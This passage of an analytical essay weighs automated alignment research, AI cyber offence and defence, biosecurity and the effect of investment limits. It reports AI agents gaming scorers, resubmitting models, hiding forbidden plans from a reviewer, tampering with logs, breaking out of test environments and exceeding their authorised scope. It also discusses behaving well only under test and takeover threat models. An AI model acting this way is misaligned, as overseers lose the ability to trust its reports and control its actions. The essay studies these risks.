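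Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That holds only within the problem people had set up, since they had already chosen the faults, built the tests and written the rules. The agents also relied heavily on published ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on a single known approach.

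On Anthropic's blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe the study more confidently than the paper does. Their post, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, says that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works. The paper drops "reliably" from its title, adds "well-characterized" and refers only to tests specified in advance. This narrower wording is more accurate because fallible people choose the benchmarks.

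A monitor that read the agents' reasoning and actions found 39 cases of cheating in 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed proposals. None of the reported methods came from cheating. The true rate may be higher, because the model that confirmed the cases was also Claude Opus 4.8 and may share the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

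One experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to a step in the bootstrapping plan. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt, which used only about 2,400 examples, brought that version to 65% on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is the best evidence so far that a model can help align a stronger successor, but it covers only the ten known faults. Sonnet 5 was also working directly to raise the audit score, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the main results, where the audit played no part in choosing the methods. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would last through long further reinforcement learning.

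### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data can detect that new data differ from its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on tabular data a 1, both clear rejections.

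The agents did all the engineering, from repairing rented machines to running hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on this work. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those the authors had started with, but the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned to explore for about 40 hours and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals without success and decided that no usable signal existed, an inference the reviewer Viet Nguyen called a "'proof by example' fallacy". Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

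AI reviewers identified many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. This gives the checking reply some support, because AI found faults it could not repair. However, both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the agents' built-in reviewer, which rejected every draft, can recognise good research.

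The human experts easily spotted the failures, which also favours the reply, but they had spent months answering the same questions themselves. Reviewers won't have that advantage when AI works on an alignment problem that nobody has solved.

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models cannot explain the contrast. The model outperformed experienced researchers when it had a score to raise, but failed when it had to decide what would count as an answer. Research with a score can continue on existing models and mainly needs computing power and better tests. The case for investing in a stronger model first therefore has to depend on open-ended research, where people would find the model's mistakes hardest to detect.

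Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They reran one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw most of the same failures, so a fault in the original set-up is less likely to explain them. They could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, and more capable models have appeared since. An AI could also be a useful research assistant without being able to write papers good enough for a conference.

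*Research acceleration* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's data about its own staff, reports that the company had an "automated research intern" by September. OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents' success rate generally rose between January and July, but people still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

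That share counts one-line corrections and rescues of failing tasks alike. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out the uncertain ones. Even so, the figure fits the findings of Kirgis and colleagues, since people at OpenAI still set research priorities and choose which results to pursue. Frequent intervention has a safety advantage because it means someone is looking at the work. A developer that removed people to gain speed would lose that check.

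### Whether developers can rely on the researcher

When people cannot judge research by its output, they can try to judge the process that produced it, as Carlsmith discusses. They might accept an argument they cannot fully check if they have good evidence that the AI system that produced it is honest and careful. Events in 2026 made such evidence harder to get.

The break-in at Hugging Face began with agents trying to pass a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was running very difficult hacking exercises in isolated environments, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and looked for answers. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on their improvised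 message board.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct on behalf of METR during six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents were involved, according to Greenblatt's summary. Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any of the exercises. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI found that this effort was pointless because its program did not make the check that the agents were trying to get past.

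An automated alignment researcher would also be trying to raise a score on problems that may have no solution. The incident shows that agents can put enormous effort into satisfying a scorer instead of doing the task, and that copies meant to work separately can cooperate to do so. Chen and colleagues found much milder cheating, but their agents had easier problems. Anyone who automates alignment research therefore has to keep the scoring program out of the agents' reach and give them an acceptable way to report failure.

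It does not show that agents sabotage safety research or want to escape human control for its own sake. These agents were doing hacking exercises with reduced safeguards. In later tests, OpenAI found that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding systems. Some agents saw what the others were doing and refused to join in. Another had doubts about running unauthorised code but ran it when a fellow agent posted "GO".

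OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning during these exercises. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, and the next kind of misbehaviour may look different. People also have to act on the warnings. An OpenAI team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

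Dangerous skill at hacking came before skill at independent research, which gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion, but the same model failed at the open-ended question that Kirgis and colleagues gave it. However, a model that can break into a company is still far from being able to overpower humanity, and a developer can confine it much better than OpenAI did. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

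Future warnings may be harder to see if models behave well whenever they recognise a test. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes AI behaviour that undermines oversight as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. It calls for tests that still work on a model that can tell it is being tested and may hide its abilities or misalignment.

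Tests can miss misbehaviour if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it does not recognise as tests. A developer who runs 1,000 tests that the model cannot recognise is almost certain to see at least one failure. If the model recognises 900 of the 1,000 tests and behaves well in them, only the other 100 can reveal the misbehaviour, and the developer has a 37% chance of seeing no failure.

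Test awareness most threatens automated research that measures how a capable model tends to behave, and alignment research depends heavily on such measurements. Some other results are unaffected. A proof, for example, is valid whether or not the model that wrote it knew about the test. Chen and colleagues rejected any training data that made the early Opus 4.8 more aware of tests, which is a sensible precaution but depends on being able to measure that awareness. A model that recognises a test is not necessarily misaligned, since it may behave the same way everywhere.

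Reading a model's reasoning could get round this problem, because it may reveal that the model suspects a test. But OpenAI warned in September that more capable systems "can become harder to monitor" and that safety work may not keep pace. It gave no rate of decline, so the warning does not show how much harder its latest models are to monitor. Since the incident, OpenAI has required this kind of monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation, and whenever models in the class of GPT-6 Astra use tools for any purpose. The company therefore depends most on monitoring for the models that may be hardest to monitor. If written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide, a low rate of detected cheating like the 2.4% in Chen's study will be less reassuring.

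OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This fault would matter more in research than in most other uses, because an automated researcher may have access to training code, chips and test results. The decision shows that tests can still find such a fault in a very capable model and that a company will sometimes hold back a release because of it. But it does not rule out internal use, which is where automated research would take place.

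### Results that would move each side

Researchers can directly test the claim that checking research is easier than producing it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that experts can judge but other people can't, and recently finished research whose results the model has not seen. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. If reviewers reliably caught errors in conceptual work they could not have produced themselves, the bootstrapping objection would be much weaker. If they kept missing persuasive errors, and missed more of them as models improved, supporters of automation could no longer rely on checking.

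Researchers could test whether AI is approaching the lower edge for open-ended work by repeating the study by Kirgis and colleagues with newer models, more papers and reviewers who do not know which papers AI wrote. The results would be most informative if the papers addressed alignment questions. If models that developers can still confine wrote good papers, that would support automating safety research. If models kept getting better at breaking out of test environments while their papers still scored 1 or 2, the case for waiting until they can do the research would weaken.

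The fixes that Chen and colleagues found also need a harder test. Researchers could apply them, train the model for several more months, and then look for faults in long tasks that the model has no reason to think are tests. Fixes that lasted would be worth much more than fixes that only scored well straight after training. If the fixes worked only in tests the model could recognise, that would suggest that automated research had taught models to pass tests without correcting their faults.

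A confirmed case of an AI system doing honest work on capabilities while secretly weakening safety research would count heavily against automating safety research. Finding no such case would do less to reassure sceptics, because successful sabotage would go undetected. Good behaviour by current models cannot settle the question either, since Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with much stronger ones. Accurate predictions would be more persuasive. Chen and colleagues propose forecasting each new model's alignment failures using only what was known about earlier models. If such forecasts were published in advance and proved right over several generations, developers would have a reason to trust the next model without relying on its own claims.

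## Can AI defences keep pace with AI attacks?

Defending against people who misuse AI requires less of the AI than alignment research does, because engineers can test a proposed repair to a program before they install it. But defenders who use a model to find security holes must fix them quickly, because attackers can use the same model to find them.

### What favours each side

The offence-defence balance compares the effort an attacker needs to do a given amount of harm with the effort a defender needs to prevent it. A defender has to protect everything an attacker might choose to strike. If a company has 2,000 computers and each has a 99.9% chance of having the latest security updates, the chance that all of them do is only about 14%. But an attacker who gets in faces a similar problem. If an attack takes 32 steps and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each one, the attacker has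 only a 19% chance of finishing unnoticed.

The maker of a program can search its code for flaws before anyone else can use it. If the maker releases the program only after fixing everything its AI tool finds, an attacker with the same tool will find little. The attacker gains an advantage if he has a better tool, or if the program was already in use when the tool appeared, as most of the world's software was. Safety then depends on how quickly a fix reaches users. Publishing the fix can even help attackers at first, because they can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw.

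### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed deliberately changing the balance between attack and defence. His programme, d/acc (defensive or decentralised acceleration), is a form of differential development with the added condition that protective technology should not put more power in a few hands. He argues that where defence is hard, people turn to a strong protector who may never give the power back. He thinks Switzerland stayed free and decentralised partly because its mountains made it hard to invade.

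Buterin wants faster work on disaster-resilient infrastructure, disease protection, computer security, and tools that help people judge disputed information. He points out that people have often repaired damage from earlier technology, such as city smog and ozone depletion, though only through deliberate effort. Those problems did harm for years before anyone fixed them, so they are poor precedents for a danger that people have only one chance to address.

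He is most optimistic about computer security. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a critique of the AI 2027 forecast, he predicts that developers will eventually run highly intelligent bug-finders on every code change before releasing it. Developers could also have AI write mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. He expects flaws to persist where people's intentions are hard to specify and in software that nobody needs to secure, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He admits that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among security experts. His evidence that bug rates are falling is weak, because it comes from a literature survey that an AI tool compiled.

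Buterin found one objection most compelling: AGI might be only three years away, which would leave too little time to build these defences. In *d/acc* (2025), he responded by proposing to make people legally liable for harm done with AI. Liability would extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI system hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, giving them a reason to secure it. If liability proved insufficient, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies signed a permission every week. He therefore wants to prepare for a pause as well as speed up defence.

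### Finding, repairing and installing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures attacking skill by the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI does not yet know whether they mark a new, faster trend.

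AISI also tests models on simulated networks. Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in later tests it succeeded in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. These tests begin after the attacker has got into the network, so they leave out the step that good basic security is meant to block. They show that attacks are getting easier, but they don't measure what the same models can do for defenders.

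Anthropic gave defenders a head start by withholding Mythos Preview from the public while offering it to about 50 organisations whose software many others depend on. Within weeks they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a more capable model, because the older one had left so many flaws undiscovered.

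Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and serious. By late May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which they had fixed 75 (14%).

That percentage makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed unannounced repairs. But serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they could not keep up. A volunteer who receives one report a week and repairs one flaw every two weeks would have 26 more unrepaired flaws after a year. An AI that finds flaws faster makes this backlog grow faster unless it also writes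 repairs that the volunteer can trust.

Companies can fix flaws in their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to repair more than 2,100 flaws. The comparison is imperfect because that total is not limited to serious flaws, but it suggests that control over the code can matter more than the strength of the model.

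Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems by the end of November. Amodei said the scale was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. Anthropic is close to a best case for defence because it has one of the strongest models, employs the engineers who make the repairs and runs the machines that need them. It is even replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, which Claude helps to write, and few hospitals or water companies could do the same.

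The number of repairs also doesn't show how many flaws remain. A second search could help estimate that. Suppose another team examined the original code and found 1,000 flaws, 900 of which Anthropic had already fixed. That would suggest Anthropic had found about 90% of the total, leaving roughly 2,000 undiscovered. The estimate of 2,000 would be too low if both teams used the same model and so tended to miss the same flaws.

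A repair protects nobody until someone installs it. Companies test updates first because a faulty one can stop a factory or a payment system, and some old equipment cannot be updated without shutting it down. A security specialist told Goldman (2026) in April that AI was making flaws far easier to find than to fix, and that for at least a year defenders would not be equipped to win the race. She expected the solution to be AI systems that rank, repair and check flaws automatically. Such systems would speed up repairs, but someone would still have to let them change machines that people depend on.

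### Biology and the limits of reasoning

A biological attacker has to handle living material, and a chatbot can only explain how. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with this. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. Participants were taught only safety and, before the trial, how to use AI. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The tasks represented the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants worked with a harmless virus.

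Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55% of the others, and got further in most parts of the work. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

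The trial was less informative than its size suggests because so few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also received the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. The study is good evidence that hands-on skill limited novices in 2025, but poor evidence about a trained biologist or a model from late 2026.

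AISI's results are more worrying. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The two findings are compatible if AI helps people more with planning the work than with doing it. In the trial, participants from both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching.

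Physical work also limits defence, and on a larger scale. An attacker needs to make a virus only once because it then copies itself, whereas defenders may need to protect billions of people. If everyone needs one dose of a vaccine and factories can make 500 million doses a month, producing eight billion takes 16 months. Even if AI cut the vaccine's design time from two months to two days, the whole effort would still take more than 16 months. Meanwhile, an outbreak that doubles every week would grow 16-fold every four weeks.

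Buterin therefore favours measures that work before anyone knows which virus is coming. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Where nobody is immune, one person with measles infects about 15 others. An 18-fold cut would lower that to about 0.8, so the outbreak would die out. But if only half of infections happen in places with cleaner air, the factor of 4 falls to 1.6 and each person infects about two others. The result depends on how many buildings get filters and lamps. Stronger AI might improve their design, but people can install the existing ones now.

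### The adaptation buffer

Defenders can prepare if they know what attackers will soon be able to do. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time available for this an adaptation buffer. It starts when a capability first appears in the strongest models, or is clearly forecast, and ends when the capability is widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that trying to permanently prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading would fail and would require increasingly intrusive surveillance. Reaching the frontier gets more expensive each year, but reaching any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. Regulators can monitor the few companies that own huge data centres, but they can't monitor everyone who owns a good gaming computer.

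*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues for reducing the harm a capability causes once it has spread. It presents this as a complement to limits on which systems developers build and release, because such limits become less practical as the number of developers grows and also block beneficial uses.

The buffer often ends when an equally capable open-weight model is released. Anyone can download and run these models, so their developers can't withdraw them or monitor their use. On hacking skills, AISI measured the open-weight lag, the time these models take to match the best closed ones, at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Suppose the lag is now about four months, and defenders get a new closed model on the day it is finished. If finding holes, repairing them and installing the fixes takes three months, defenders finish a month before attackers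 can download an equally capable model. If it takes nine months, users are exposed for five months, and defenders working at a steady pace will have closed only 44% of the holes when the open-weight model arrives.

If a more capable model appears every four months, defenders using the nine-month process are always working through at least two rounds of flaws at once. Defenders also benefit from a head start only once they can use the model. If a developer shares it with them two months late, even the three-month process ends a month after attackers catch up.

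Toner would lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open equivalents and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Faster repair has the same effect as a longer buffer. In the nine-month case, defenders could avoid the exposure by cutting five months from the repair process or by keeping equivalent models out of circulation five months longer. A limit on investment helps if it also slows the followers, but if it slows only the leaders, the followers catch up and the next dangerous capability spreads sooner after it first appears.

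The buffer protects against people who have to wait for a capability to spread, but not against a thief who steals the frontier model's weights or against the frontier model itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on their developer's newest models, before any outsider had an equivalent.

### A superintelligent opponent

Toner says that her argument does not cover AI takeover, because people have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves. A defender can use a better model than a human criminal has, but not if the attacker is itself the most capable system in the world. Even if a company has stopped human hackers a thousand times, that is little evidence that it could stop such a system, which could find kinds of attack that nobody has thought to defend against.

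The defences might also be unreliable. In a discussion of Buterin's critique on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), the AI researcher Abram Demski pointed out that the best AI systems in the AI 2027 scenario are allied and would build the defensive technology themselves. They could fail to produce anything that threatened their plans, or make it badly. Kokotajlo thought that an aligned system six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the frontier, but he expected alignment work to delay a careful company by more than that. Yudkowsky argued that defenders rarely build protection in advance, even when they could, and asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

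Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences hardly change. If the strongest AI can cover the plains with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings. Defenders also don't need a complete victory, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter a system that already has much to lose. He says this holds only if the leading AI does not control local police and health defences, cannot hack them all at once, and does not persuade people that defending themselves is unnecessary.

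Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeover risks, thought a six-month lead mattered less than Kokotajlo believed, because broad physical infrastructure takes years to build. That delay limits a misaligned AI as well as its opponents. He also proposed checking for sabotage by asking human experts and the AI separately for the 50 best defensive projects, and treating a good idea that the AI omitted as a warning sign. Kokotajlo answered that experts would disagree about which omissions were suspicious, so a company that already trusted its AI would be unlikely to act. The check could catch a system about as capable as the experts, but it would not reveal that the AI had withheld an idea none of them had thought of.

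Computer security may be the field where defenders need to trust the AI least. If a model writes a program together with a formal proof that it is safe, a small, well-tested checker can confirm the proof whatever the model's motives. A superintelligence could not exploit a mistake that the proof rules out, but it could still exploit a fault in the checker or the hardware, a gap in the specification, or the people who hold the passwords. Most software in use also does not yet have such a proof.

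Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that more time would help defenders. Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less dangerous still in thirty. He wants capable AI spread widely enough that no single system gets far ahead. Kokotajlo also opposes building a single dominant AI, but he thinks offence generally beats defence in AI. He would rely on international control of AGI development and on ensuring the most powerful systems at any time are aligned.

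## How much would less money slow AI progress?

Limiting investment is one way to give defenders and alignment researchers more time, which would help both. How much time it gains depends on how much of AI progress comes from greater spending rather than from cheaper chips and better methods.

An accounting identity separates the three contributions:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

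*Trends in AI*, which the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 a year and training costs by a factor of 3.5. Compute per dollar therefore grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year (5 ÷ 3.5). Epoch AI's direct measure of chip performance per dollar is slightly higher, at 1.49. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3.5 × 1.4 × 3, or about 15, a year.

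If developers froze their spending, the first factor would be 1 and effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year instead of 15-fold. Capability has risen roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, and the logarithm of 4.2 is 53% of the logarithm of 15, so progress would continue at about half its present pace. A one-year freeze would leave developers between five and six months behind where they would otherwise have been.

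Halving training budgets once and then letting them grow as before would set developers back by only about three months. An estimate based on capital expenditure alone would be about a year, but training budgets have grown faster than capital expenditure, and better chips and methods make up for part of the lost funding.

A rough check suggests that the example is about the right size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates that imply each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute should then add about 18 points a year, compared with the 14 that Epoch AI measures.

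The table shows that the result is sensitive to the efficiency figure. It holds growth in training compute at 5 times a year and the contribution of cheaper chips at 1.4.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute if spending grows | Effective compute if spending is frozen | Share of present pace kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 8 times | 2.2 times | 39% |
| 3 times | 15 times | 4.2 times | 53% |
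| 6 times | 30 times | 8.4 times | 63% |
| 10 times | 50 times | 14 times | 67% |
| 60 times | 300 times | 84 times | 78% |

### Why estimates of efficiency differ

Researchers have published estimates for every row of the table. The lowest is in Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which holds training data and model size fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3× a year from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6×. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. The highest is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

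Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary partly because data is scarce. Developers seldom publish how much compute they used, so many estimates rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240-million-fold in a year, which is implausible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models in this way and got estimates ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold a year. Statistical models are less sensitive to individual comparisons but need assumptions of their own. One of Ho's assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill, an economist, argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

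The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's figure measures how quickly the compute needed to match existing capabilities falls. Later developers can match them with less compute through distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation helps much less in building a model that surpasses all existing ones. Most estimates count better training data as an efficiency gain, but Gundlach's does not, and Ho suspects that data accounts for most of the gains.

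The explanation that matters most for a spending limit is that some methods help much more at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Ho's account of the paper, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Extending that trend to the scale of recent large models gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. The researchers attribute 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to this change of design. If they are right, much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from a few old ones that help more as developers buy more compute, so a spending freeze would slow efficiency gains as well as growth in compute. However, the extrapolation covers about five orders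 of magnitude, and Ho points out that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

### Experiments need compute too

Researchers need chips to find out which ideas work, so improvements in efficiency depend on compute. The identity leaves out this dependence. Only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Most of the rest went into experiments. A cut in the compute budget would therefore fall largely on the work that produces better methods.

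Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how severe the effect could be. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. They also allow for new ideas getting harder to find. Under these assumptions, algorithmic efficiency grows in the long run at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. Training and experiments share a budget, so both slow down together. In their model, if compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, time horizons also grow half as fast.

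Compute now grows 5 times a year and efficiency 3 times. If efficiency growth slows in proportion to compute growth, as they assume, then freezing spending would cut compute growth to 1.4 times a year and efficiency growth to about 1.26 times. Effective compute would grow about 1.8 times a year instead of 4.2, and progress would continue at a fifth of its present pace instead of half. That fraction is the same whichever efficiency estimate is right, because efficiency growth slows in the same proportion as compute growth.

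Whitfill and colleagues also applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

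The evidence for the model is incomplete. The researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where only the compute changes, and found that time horizons rose with compute much as the theory predicts. This supports the link between compute and capability but does not test whether better methods depend on compute alone, the assumption that lowers the predicted pace from half to a fifth. METR's finding that Anthropic's models began to improve faster without faster growth in training compute is also hard to fit to the model, unless the company's experimental compute grew faster. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected more investment in algorithms to offset part of any compute slowdown.

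The effect of a funding cut therefore depends heavily on whether extra researchers can make up for missing chips. If clever planning can replace experiments, a laboratory that loses half its compute can hire more people and carry on. Hiring won't help if every idea needs a large test run, because the new ideas will have to wait for compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily labour can replace compute and gets opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes. In the other, which accounts for experiments that grow along with frontier models, they are strong complements, and more labour achieves almost nothing without more compute. Laboratory experience gives some support to the second model. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look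 good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

### Paying for AI researchers

A compute budget now buys AI labour as well as experiments, so a cut removes some of both. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from pasting short pieces of chatbot code into their editors to using agents that write whole files. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

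The same development could eventually weaken a spending limit, because recursive self-improvement might speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the conditions for this by multiplying three numbers: how strongly research effort raises efficiency, how strongly efficiency raises capability, and how strongly capability raises research effort. If the product is more than 1, progress accelerates even when human labour and training compute stay constant.

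Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and efficiency both triple each year, which makes the first number 1. The last is about 6.5 points on the Epoch index. For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, the middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means each additional point must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. By this calculation, AI progress has not yet reached the threshold, although the gain has been rising.

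The margin is less safe than it looks because the threshold depends on the disputed efficiency estimate. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls below 9%, to about 7%. The 100-fold rise at OpenAI suggests that research effort may be growing faster than that, which would raise the threshold again. Two of the researchers write in a summary for METR (2026) that bottlenecks in data, computing or experiments could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they cannot rule out a long and rapid one.

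Later work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour in research but deliberately leaves out compute shortages. A July report listed under Epoch AI's *AI software progress* adds another possible limit, which is that millions of AI researchers may be unable to split up a problem and combine the results. If the loop did become self-sustaining, a freeze on spending would come too late to keep progress slow, and the only way to do so would be to take chips out of use.

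### Whether scarcity breeds efficiency

A developer with less money has more reason to look for cheaper methods, which could offset part of a funding cut. The usual example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came close to matching OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, within months and with less training compute. DeepSeek's models save compute by running only part of the network for each token.

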